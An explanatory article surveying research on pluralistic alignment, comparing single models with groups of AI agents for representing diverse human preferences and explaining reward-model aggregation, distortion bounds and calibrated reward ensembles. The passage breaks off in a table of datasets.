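# Can groups of AI agents represent diverse human preferences better than a single model?

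## Diverse preferences, single models and groups of agents

A large language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, and its developers tune it on human judgments so that it gives answers people approve of. On many questions, people approve of different answers. Some of this disagreement comes from error, as when a rater misreads the question, but much of it comes from differences in values, interests and circumstances. In those cases, no single answer suits everyone. Judgments that differ for reasons other than error are called heterogeneous preferences, and pluralistic alignment is the effort to build AI systems that represent them.

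One proposed route is to divide the work among several agents, each standing for a community, a value or a person. An agent here is a model instance with its own role, instructions, training or data, whose output another part of the system uses. A combining step (a voting rule, an average, or another model that reads everything and writes a summary) then turns the agents' outputs into one result. *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) argues that "one LLM is not enough", where LLM means large language model. It argues that a single model reinforces the majority in its training data, and that adding more varied text alone will not fix this. Whether groups of agents do better depends a good deal on what "represent" means and on what counts as one model.

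### Three ways to represent a disagreement

The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses a running example of an invented city deciding whether to expand its car-free streets. Some residents want to expand them broadly, some want expansion with exemptions, and some want to keep access as it is.

Suppose a resident asks an AI system the question. The system could set out all three positions in one answer. It could also reason consistently from a standpoint the resident has requested, such as one that puts access for people with limited mobility first. Or it could give one position per answer, varying its choice so that over many answers each position appears in proportion to the share of residents who hold it, which in this example is 50%, 30% and 20%.

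Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, gave these aims their names and their formal definitions.

Overton pluralism means laying out the range of reasonable views. It is named after the "Overton window", a political science term for the ideas that the public regards as acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The window for a question is the set of all reasonable answers, and an Overton-pluralistic model outputs that whole set and nothing outside it. Drawing the window is hard. If 2% of residents want to ban cars from the entire city, the definition alone does not settle whether the answer should include their view. Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling people and setting a minimum level of support. They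 also warn that a badly drawn window produces false balance, in which a fringe claim gets as much space as a well-supported one.

Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a requested perspective, defined by an attribute such as a culture, a school of political thought or a particular value. A broad attribute can lead to stereotyped answers. For example, people with limited mobility do not all want the same streets. One may want fewer cars near the pavement, while another may depend on being driven to the door.

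Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer with the same probability as a stated population would. Sorensen and colleagues propose it for uses such as piloting surveys or simulating populations. It is not well suited to giving advice, because someone who asks once gets one position and may never learn of the others. The model also reproduces common opinions in proportion, even when they are harmful, and someone must first choose the population it should match.

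A system can succeed at one of these aims and fail at the others. An answer can list all three positions on the streets without showing how many people hold each. A model that matches the 50/30/20 split may still argue poorly from a wheelchair user's standpoint. Sorensen and colleagues wrote their definitions for any "model or system", so they don't require more than one agent.

### How human judgments reach the model

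After training a language model on a large body of text, developers collect human comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they use many such comparisons to train a separate reward model, which scores answers and tends to score preferred ones higher. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model towards high-scoring answers. A common variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the compared pairs. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) breaks the process into a series of choices: how to elicit judgments, aggregate them into a model, generalise beyond the collected data, and turn the result into behaviour. Usually one reward model serves all raters,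 so disagreement among them tends to disappear at the aggregation step.

People often disagree when they rate AI answers, so a single model could miss much of that disagreement. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to each rate five answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness. When several people rated the same answer, their ratings differed about 85% of the time. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression that included country, age, gender, politics and ethnicity, so they presumably describe the odds of a higher rating rather than points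 on the five-point scale. The answers came from a small model without safety filtering, which probably produced more disagreement than a commercial product would.

These data suggest two problems with assigning one agent to each group. First, which groups differed depended on what people were judging. Gender had a significant effect on ratings of toxicity but not of emotional awareness, while politics and ethnicity had a significant effect on ratings of emotional awareness but not of toxicity. Second, members of the same group often disagreed with each other. On toxicity, Ali and colleagues report agreement within groups of between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An agent that gives a single view for "women" or "conservatives" would therefore leave out much of the disagreement within that group.

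### From one model to many agents

The designs that researchers compare under the heading of "one model or many" fall along a range, depending mainly on what makes their voices differ.

A single model can be instructed to give one even-handed answer. *Modular Pluralism* (2024), by Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, studies specialised models working together and uses this approach as a comparison, with the prompt "Make sure your response reflects diverse values and perspectives."

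The same model can also play several people. *Beyond Alignment* (2026), a study of culturally mixed groups of agents, gives each agent a cultural identity through its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before any question. Each agent, called a persona agent, then answers the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire, in that role. Persona agents may all run on the same backbone, the underlying language model, in which case they can express only what the backbone already contained about a culture.

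*Modular Pluralism* uses six community models, each a copy of a small open model trained further on news or social media texts from the political left, centre or right. Each comments on the user's question, and a larger general model then uses the comments in one of three ways. To cover the range of views, it summarises the comments. To follow one perspective, it picks the comment that fits best and bases its answer on that. To match a population, it works out how likely it would be to give each answer after reading each comment in turn, and the system averages the results, weighted by community size.

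Agents may also run on different underlying models, whose developers use different training data and tuning. In one experiment in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), models from five companies argued on behalf of simulated people over how to divide a budget.

Delegate agents, which each speak for one named person and hold information about that person, differ most from the single model. In their work with human participants, Anthis and colleagues had an agent interview each participant and then take the participant's place in a discussion with other agents. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where each user has a permanent delegate that keeps a written memory of the user's views. While the user is away, the agent can run on a schedule, join debates if it judges its memory sufficient, write an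 opinion and rank proposed group statements. Users can inspect and correct what their agents have written. Low and colleagues add that these agents have no perspectives of their own and only convey the user's.

These designs overlap. The community models in *Modular Pluralism* share one model and differ only in small trainable add-ons, with one set per community. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes methods that attach similar add-ons to a shared model for each individual user, but few people would call the result a group of agents.

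A single model may also set different perspectives against each other as it reasons. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working, called a trace, before they answer. They ran 8,262 test problems and used another model to label the traces. After adjustment for trace length, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, switched perspective in about 21 percentage points more of its traces than DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model with the same origin. Kim and colleagues describe this as an internal debate between voices with different personalities and expertise. Because the problems came from standard tests of logic, mathematics, science and following instructions, the study is evidence of varied approaches to a problem, but it does not establish that any of the voices resembles a real community.

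*PACE*, a proposal for comparing agents with single models, classifies systems by how information flows between model calls (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026). A system counts as multi-agent if at least one call receives text from a separate line of calls. This definition treats five models from five companies that each answer once and then vote as a single-agent system, because none of them receives another's answer, but it treats one model that drafts five answers and then uses them all to write a synthesis as a multi-agent system.

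Results about "multi-agent systems" therefore need to be labelled by kind. If persona agents that share one underlying model all drift to the same opinion, that is weak evidence about delegates who have each interviewed a different person. If six community models cover more views than a plain model, the gain may come from the extra texts and have little to do with the number of models. A study in which delegates satisfy the people they speak for does not show that prompted personas would satisfy anyone.

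### Measuring whether people are represented

The usual measure of Overton pluralism is value coverage, the share of the views in a reference list that a response expresses. For example, a response that mentions two of the three positions on car-free streets has a coverage of two thirds. *Modular Pluralism* took its lists from a dataset of everyday situations and the values at stake in each. To decide which values a response expressed, it used an automatic classifier that judges whether one text supports another.

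Longer lists of views can score higher on coverage, though. A response that lists ten positions, including all three that residents hold, gets the maximum score of 1. Wu and Bodhwani therefore also measure validity, the share of the views in a response that appear on the reference list, which is 0.3 in this example. Both measures depend on the quality of the reference list, so it matters who proposed the views on it and who decided which were defensible.

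For distributional pluralism the comparison is between two sets of shares, one from people (P) and one from the system (Q). Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

Total variation distance runs from 0 to 1 and equals the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If residents split 50/30/20 among three options and a model always recommends the most popular one, broad expansion, the distance is ½ (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.5. The measure also works outside opinion polls. Anthis and colleagues use it to compare the budget a person wants with the budget a group of agents settles on.

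Jensen-Shannon distance starts from the average of the two distributions, M = ½ (P + Q), and measures how far each lies from it:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is Σ P(y) log(P(y)/M(y)) in the first term. The KL divergence between P and Q can be infinite when Q assigns no probability to an answer that P contains, and comparing each with their average avoids this. The formula gives the divergence, and the distance is its square root. For the model that always recommends broad expansion, the divergence is about 0.31 and the distance about 0.56, using base-2 logarithms. Papers do not always make clear which of the two they report or which base they use, and Wu and Bodhwani ask that they do.

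A system's answers can be a small total variation distance from people's answers and still omit a minority view. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's invented cases, people choose three answers with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while a system gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The distance is only 0.1, but the system never gives the answer chosen by one person in ten. Researchers can measure a model's shares by looking at the probabilities it assigns to each option, sampling many answers and counting them, or asking it to estimate percentages, and these methods are not interchangeable.

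The best argument for checking a model's predictions by group, as well as in total, is the survey's example of two groups of equal size. In one group 80% of people choose option A, and in the other 20% do. A model that swaps the two figures still predicts the correct total of 50%, even though it is wrong about both groups.

| Share choosing option A | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
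| People | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Model | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Total variation distance | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The model matches the population as a whole perfectly but is off by 0.6 for each group. Wu and Bodhwani present this as a mathematical possibility and do not claim to have observed it. The same could happen with a group of agents. If each column were replaced by an agent that misrepresented its own group in the same way, the equally weighted average of the two would still match the population. An accurate total is therefore not evidence that any single agent represents its community accurately.

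Equal weights also cause a problem, the survey points out, because the result depends on how the designer divides the views among agents. If each of the three positions on car-free streets has one agent, broad expansion gets a third of the weight. If the designer instead splits its supporters between two agents, one for clean air and one for road safety, the position gets half, even though no resident has changed their mind.

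To measure steerable pluralism, Wu and Bodhwani take the distance between the unprompted model's answers and the group's real answers, then subtract the distance after the model is told to answer as that group. Only a positive result means that the model has moved towards the group. Suppose residents with limited mobility split 20/60/20 over the three positions and the unprompted model gives 50/30/20, at a total variation distance of 0.3. Told to answer as such a resident, the model picks "expand with exemptions" every time. This is the group's most common answer, but the distance has grown to 0.4 because the model leaves out the 40% of residents who hold the other two positions.

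All of these measures require a human reference, meaning a set of people whose recorded judgments are compared with the system's output. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, makes the general point that nobody can call a system aligned without saying for whom. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish references drawn from whole populations, countries or regions, and subgroups. Finer groups reveal more but contain fewer respondents, so sampling noise can eventually be mistaken for a difference of opinion. Wu and Bodhwani treat fidelity to a single individual as a related but separate problem, because predicting one user well does not show that a system represents a population. Delegate agents mostly address that individual problem. Variety among the agents cannot replace a human reference, since agents can differ widely from one another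 without resembling any actual respondents. Of the 70 works the survey collected, only 29 specified both an aim and an empirically grounded reference strictly enough to enter its main comparison.

### What a fair test needs

The claim to be tested is that a group of agents matches a specified human reference more closely than a single model does, for a stated aim and with equal resources. Feng and colleagues make a similar claim, though they acknowledge that research on collaborating models has no agreed method of evaluation. They accept that developers could patch the gaps in a single model, or that many communities could help train one shared model. They argue against both options partly on the practical grounds of cost, the many open models already available for reuse, and companies' incentives. These grounds don't establish how a well-built single model would score.

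The test should therefore use a strong single model. A model that hasn't been asked for more than one view is easy to beat at listing views. Better comparisons are a model with a careful prompt for diversity, a model trained for the aim in question, or a model that drafts several answers and then merges them. For free-form answers, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends something close to the last of these, with an equal number of tokens (the word fragments models read and write). For mathematics, the standard comparison is a model that answers many times and takes a majority vote, but on a contested question such a vote discards the minority views that the system is supposed to keep.

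Comparisons between groups and single models have to equalize computation because agents use a lot of it. Five agents that exchange messages for two rounds make about ten calls where a single model makes one, and extra calls can improve results even without any exchange. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) counts each message twice, since one agent writes it and another has to read it. *PACE* credits a group with a gain only over a single model that used at least as much computation, and rejects the claim of a gain if a single model that used no more than the group did as well. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that single models matched or beat groups once both could use the same number of thinking tokens. Those tasks required chaining several facts to reach a correct answer, so the result is a warning about method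 and doesn't settle questions about preferences.

Information is also a resource, and the easiest one to overlook. If six community models draw on partisan news, or delegates have interviewed the people they speak for, the single model should have access to the same texts and interviews. Anthis and colleagues partly did this. Their single model interviewed the participant itself and also received four mock interviews with simulated people, so it had several people's views and lacked only the discussion between agents.

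## What is lost when one reward score stands for everyone

Several papers prove mathematically that something is lost when one reward model is fitted to everyone's comparisons, and much of the case for using several agents starts from these results. The papers measure the loss in different ways, though, and most of their remedies still use one language model.

### From a 60/40 split to a single answer

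Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A ≻ B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The predicted probability that a rater chooses A depends only on the gap between the two scores. Training adjusts the scores to best predict people's choices. If 60% of raters choose A, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405.

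The gap between the reward scores for A and B is the same in two different situations. Sixty raters out of a hundred may firmly prefer A while forty firmly prefer B, or all hundred may lean slightly towards A and pick it 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model describes the second situation, in which everyone shares one set of scores and chooses with some noise. When it is applied to the first, it treats the forty raters' preference for B as noise.

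When developers train the language model on these scores, they add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, equal to a weight λ times the KL divergence from it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains that the optimal trained model gives each answer y a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r(y)/λ).

Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often. With λ = 1, the trained model gives A 60% of the time, so the split survives. With λ = 0.1, the odds in favour of A rise from 1.5 to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives A about 98% of the time. With no penalty, it always gives A. In this two-answer case, the score still contains the 60/40 split, so any loss of it happens in the later training. Some developers discard the split sooner. According to the survey, many prominent systems reduce several raters' labels to a majority vote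 before fitting the reward model, which makes a 60% majority look the same as a 95% one.

### Why a second choice can win

With three or more answers, the score can misrepresent what people prefer. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study comparisons that depend on "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive as input, such as the rater's identity. They prove that Bradley-Terry training on such comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

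In the invented city, answer A recommends broad expansion of the car-free streets, B recommends expansion with exemptions, and C recommends no change. This time, suppose 60% of raters rank them A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| | Share preferring it to A | to B | to C | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, broad expansion | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B, with exemptions | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
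| C, no change | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

B wins, although 60% of raters put A first. When the scores fit the data best, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, equals its actual average win rate. Otherwise, raising or lowering that answer's score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores rank the answers in the same order as the Borda points.

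In this example, B's score is about 0.31 above A's and 1.55 above C's. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, but 60% actually prefer A to B. A penalty weight of 1 also no longer preserves the original shares. A model that starts with equal probabilities would, after training, give B about 51% of the time, A 38% and C 11%, even though C is nobody's first choice.

Whether this is a failure depends on the aim. The survey describes Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, and if a system can give only one answer, expansion with exemptions may be sensible. But the rule doesn't serve distributional pluralism, and critics say it rewards blandness.

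The winner also depends on which answers the raters happened to see. B's lead over A comes entirely from its unanimous win over C. If "no change" made up less than a fifth of the drafts in the comparisons, A would win, even though no rater had changed their mind. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so the mix of drafts can easily be lopsided. The survey reports a fix by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, but someone must first decide when two answers count as similar.

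Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 80% of users lose 1 point of value when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning it is worth 3.2 points to the average user, but 80% of users would still prefer a chatbot that leaves it out.

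Such reversals don't always happen. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, the fitted scores rank answers by their average value. They also prove that no method that uses only comparisons and gives each answer one fixed score can always recover that ranking, however much data it has. They don't claim that average value is always the right target, and they warn that catering to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous. Arrow's theorem implies that replacing Borda count with another voting rule would bring other flaws.

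All of this assumes unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable score for each answer. Real reward models compute every score from the same parameters, which can introduce further errors. The survey describes a result by Ge and colleagues in which every rater prefers the same answer of a pair, yet the fitted reward model scores the other one higher.

### What the impossibility result bounds

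Probably the most direct argument against a single reward model is what Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) call an impossibility result, which they prove in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They assume that the population consists of a finite number of groups, each with its own probabilities of preferring one answer to another. They also assume that a reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and that the size of the feature vector is at most D.

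One reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons approximates the average of the groups' probabilities, weighted by their shares of the data. Say 20% of raters prefer the shorter of two answers 90% of the time, and the other 80% prefer it 40% of the time. The pooled figure is 50%, which is 10 points from the majority's figure and 40 points from the minority's. Chakraborty and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on how far the pooled reward parameters φ* lie from those of a group u:

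‖φ* − φ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − η(u)) / 4D

Here η(u) is group u's share of the data, and ε measures how distinctive the group is. Relative to some other group chosen as a reference point, ε is how much further away group u lies, in total variation distance, than the furthest remaining group. With only two groups, ε is the distance between them. The bound applies only when ε is positive, so with many groups it may not cover a group whose preferences fall in the middle.

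The main theorem extends this mismatch to the language model. It compares a model trained on the pooled reward with one trained only for group u. The pooled model scores lower on group u's own reward, by at least an amount that grows as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive. The direction of this result is more certain than its size, because the proof sketch squares the reward mismatch, which would also square ε(1 − η(u)), but the printed bound contains that expression only to the first power.

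The theorem compares a single model with models tailored to each group, and this choice of benchmark affects what follows from it. If two groups want different answers to the same prompt, any model that treats everyone alike must fall short of a tailored model for at least one of them, however it was trained. This includes the remedy in *MaxMin-RLHF*, which also produces one language model for everyone. Pooling everyone's preferences into one reward score also makes small, distinctive groups bear most of the shortfall.

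The remedy has two stages. In the first, an algorithm starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best explains that rater's choices. It then refits each reward model on the raters assigned to it and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. In the second stage, the language model trains at each step on the reward of whichever group currently fares worst.

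Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the idea on film reviews with GPT-2, a small early language model. In their data, 80% of the preferences were for positive reviews and 20% for short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long-winded text, while the max-min method produced text that was positive and short. A review can easily be both, so the groups in this test didn't really conflict.

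A larger test used a model with 7 billion parameters and raters simulated by GPT-4. With equal groups, a single reward model predicted one group's choices 67% of the time and the other's 70%. When the first group outnumbered the second ten to one, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than chance. The clustering algorithm sorted all the simulated raters correctly after four rounds. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. On the same pair of groups, the max-min model won 57.5% of comparisons by the majority's standard and 60% by the minority's, against 55.1% and 45.1% for the model trained on the single reward from the ten-to-one split. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so the minority's gain of 14.9 points is more convincing than the majority's gain of 2.4.

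The remedy relies on two assumptions that deserve more scrutiny than they usually get. The first is that one group's scores can be compared with another's to find the worst-off group. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so adding 5 to every score in one group changes none of that group's predicted preferences but could change which group counts as worst off. The second is that group size shouldn't matter, so a group of 1% can affect training as much as a group of 60%. Some people will see that as the point of an egalitarian rule, but it gives whoever defines the groups a great deal of influence.

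### How far training can fall short of average welfare

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) considers a less demanding standard than protecting minorities, which is whether training on comparisons produces answers that are good for users on average. In its model, each user values each answer between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers by a personal Bradley-Terry rule, in which a parameter β sets how reliably choices follow values. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get half of the value that was possible.

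If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

For β = 5 this is about 2.5. An example adapted from the proof shows why. Suppose 20% of users value answer A at 1 and everything else at 0, while 80% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. When offered A and an alternative, the minority picks A 99% of the time and the majority picks the alternative 62% of the time, so the overall vote splits almost exactly 50/50. The alternatives also tie with each other, so the data don't distinguish A from the rest. Yet A is worth 0.20 to the average user and each alternative only 0.08. With many alternatives, a method that has to guess will almost always miss A.

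The loss arises because choice probabilities level off as preferences get stronger. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it moves the probability of choosing A only about four times as far from 50%. More data of this kind would not help.

Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback does worse than this minimum. With no limit on how far the language model can move from its starting point, its distortion is at least roughly β for large β, and at most of the order of β². With the usual limit, distortion can grow exponentially in β, and direct preference optimisation has the same problem in this analysis. In a three-answer example from Gölz and colleagues, nearly all comparisons involve a popular answer that the starting model almost never gives. The fitted scores are accurate for that answer but wrong about the other two, which are the only ones the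 model can realistically choose between. This example requires a large mismatch between the answers that raters compared and those the starting model gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can get when the two match.

One existing method, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the theoretical minimum. It uses pairwise preferences directly instead of scores, and looks for a model whose answers would win at least half of the time, on average over users, against those of any other model within the permitted distance from the starting point. The result is still a single model, and it doesn't necessarily reflect minority preferences. In the city example, A beats both B and C with 60% of the vote, so with no limit on distance from the starting point, the method would always give A, which is the last choice of 40% of raters.

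The lower bound covers every method that turns one anonymous comparison per user into a choice of answers, so a group of agents trained on those comparisons would face the same limit. Better information overcomes this limit. According to the survey, two comparisons from each rater can be enough, under certain structural assumptions, to identify the types of rater in the population, and the time a rater takes to choose may show how strongly they feel.

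### One model with more than one score

These results are evidence against using a single score for everyone, but much weaker evidence against using a single model, because one model can output different scores for different people, or something more informative than a score.

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, called distributional preference learning, has the reward model output a whole distribution of scores for each answer. In one version the distribution is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the probability that A beats B is

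Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.1, A almost always wins. If both are 2, A wins only 64% of the time. A wide curve marks an answer on which raters disagree, or on which something else unrecorded is affecting their choices.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a public dataset in which some raters judged which of two chatbot responses was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. They trained reward models on the data without indicating which criterion each rater had used. The share of variation that the visible text explained was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the two combined, so the method detected the hidden conflict.

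They then looked at jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful response. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response to the safe one for 25% of these prompts. A second version of the method spreads probability over a fixed list of scores. Judging each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution cut the rate of harmful preferences to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Judging by the average of the same distribution gave a rate of 32%, so the benefit came from using the spread.

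This shows that one model can detect disagreement, but the disagreement here was between two sets of instructions. The method also doesn't record who holds which view. The formula treats the scores of A and B as independent, so the model can learn that opinions on broad expansion are divided without learning that the people who oppose it are the same people who would accept no change.

A related method, *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026), has a similar limit. It modifies direct preference optimisation so that the strength of preferences follows a learned distribution. One of its test datasets, PRISM, contains judgments from more than 1,500 people with recorded demographics. On PRISM, ordinary training tended to learn the preferences of education groups with few raters less well than the average suggested. MixDPO improved the average across groups without lowering the overall average.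 But it varies only the strength of preferences and still ranks the answers in the same order for everyone, so it can't represent two people who want opposite things.

Variational preference learning lets a reward model score the same answer differently for different users. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the reward model a second input, a short list of numbers z that represents what is distinctive about a user. An encoder network estimates z, and how uncertain that estimate is, from a few of the user's past comparisons. The reward model then scores answers as r(y, z), and the Bradley-Terry formula applies separately for each value of z. Training rewards the system for predicting the user's other choices and penalises it when z moves too far from a standard distribution. A language model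 can also take z as an input, so that the same model gives long answers to a user who likes detail and short answers to another user.

The method needs no demographic information or texts from the user's community, which is the main contrast Poddar and colleagues draw with *Modular Pluralism*. Developers only need to record which comparisons came from the same person. On their language datasets, Poddar and colleagues report reward models 10–25% better than existing approaches, including distributional preference learning. In simulated robot tasks, the system also used the encoder's uncertainty to choose informative questions, so it learned a user's preferences from fewer answers.

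However, the encoder can fail. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) includes plots of z in which different kinds of user sometimes form clearly separate clusters and sometimes blur into one. When they blur together, the reward model has reverted to treating everyone alike, even though its design allows for differences.

The most direct way to address the distortion results is to use a single model that knows which groups a user belongs to. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) starts with a case that has two answers and two equally common types of user, where each type values a different answer at 1 and the other at 0. Any fixed mixture of answers gives an average value of ½. A model that can tell the types apart gives everyone their preferred answer, for an average of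 1.

Their algorithm allows groups to overlap, so a user can be young, rural and religious at once. It keeps a separate mixture of answers for each group, combines the mixtures for the groups a user belongs to, and updates them after that user's one comparison. With enough data, each group gets the same guarantee that Gölz and colleagues proved for the whole population, measured against the best fixed mixture for that group. The guarantee improves towards a distortion of 1 when the members of a group share a favourite answer that the model is free to give. When group membership is unrelated to preferences, the earlier lower bound still applies.

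Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. For the worst-served group, average distortion was 1.08, meaning that the best fixed mixture would have given that group 8% more value than the algorithm did. For Nash learning, it was 1.28. Their only test on text used a language model's ratings of six answers to one question. Developers must also choose the groups in advance, and the number of comparisons needed rises as the smallest group shrinks.

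Scores that vary by user help only where different users can receive different answers. A city has to choose one plan for its streets, and knowing exactly what each resident wants doesn't determine which plan to choose. The same problem arises when a group of agents has to combine its answers into one. If a reward model trained on pooled comparisons picks the winner from three agents that argue for A, B and C, it will pick B, just as it would if a single model had drafted all three.

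## What separate agents can and cannot restore in theory

Two reward functions can reproduce the votes in the invented city, although no single set of scores could. In that city, 60% of raters ranked the plans A, B, C (broad expansion, exemptions, no change) and 40% ranked them B, C, A. One function uses the majority's ranking and has a weight of 0.6, and the other uses the minority's ranking and has a weight of 0.4. Combining them gives the same results as the raters' votes, with A beating both B and C by 60 to 40 and B beating C unanimously.

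### Matching the split on every pair

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, call this property pairwise calibration. Take a prompt x and two answers y₁ and y₂, and let p* be the share of people who prefer y₁. An ensemble consists of k reward functions r₁ to r_k with weights α₁ to α_k that add up to 1. The weight it puts behind y₁ is

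p̂(x, y₁, y₂) = Σ α_j · 1[r_j(x, y₁) > r_j(x, y₂)]

where the bracketed term is 1 if reward function j prefers y₁ and 0 if it doesn't. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the squared gap (p̂ − p*)², averaged over prompts and pairs of answers, is at most ε. An ε of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 10 percentage points.

Developers can then train a separate language model as an agent on each reward function. The system can show every agent's answer, choose the agent that best fits a user, or draw one at random according to the weights. Developers don't need to know who the raters are or which groups they belong to, but they do need several people to judge each pair, since otherwise the data contain no split to match.

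A small ensemble of reward functions can closely match the share of a population that prefers one option to another. Halpern and colleagues prove this by drawing k people at random and giving each person's preferences equal weight. On any pair of options, the sample's share differs from the population's share, p*, only by sampling error, and the expected squared error is p*(1 − p*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one sample must do as well as the average sample, so 1/(4ε) reward functions, rounded up, are enough to keep the mean squared error within ε. That means 25 functions for a typical error of 10 percentage points and 100 for 5 points, however large the population is.

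This guarantee covers the average comparison and does little to ensure that small groups are represented. About 60% of random draws of 25 people would include no one from a group that makes up 2% of the population. An ensemble that left out this group but was otherwise exact would be off by at most 2 percentage points on any pair, so the omission would barely raise the calibration error.

Pairwise shares also don't determine how people rank all the options. Suppose half the residents rank three plans A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, so every pair splits 50/50. Two agents with the rankings B, A, C and C, A, B also split every pair 50/50. They are perfectly calibrated, yet neither ranks A first, even though half the residents do. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data cannot show how many people rank each answer first, and suggest collecting full rankings or asking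 people to choose the best of several answers.

An agent's answers can also differ from what its reward function favours. Each agent starts from the same language model, and the usual penalty for moving away from it leaves some probability on answers that the agent's own reward function ranks lower. The calibrated shares carry over fully to the answers only as the penalty approaches zero.

Finding a good ensemble is harder than proving that one exists. Even with a single prompt and known vote shares, Halpern and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated ensemble, unless a large class of problems that computer scientists believe are hard turns out to be easy. They therefore use a heuristic that adds reward models one at a time. The first model learns the observed vote shares, each later one learns the remaining gap, and the heuristic refits all the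 weights after each addition.

They built ensembles of eight reward models this way from Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, on four datasets.

| Dataset | Pairs of answers | Judgments per pair | Average majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 | 63% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| PersonalLLM (automated scorers) | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% |

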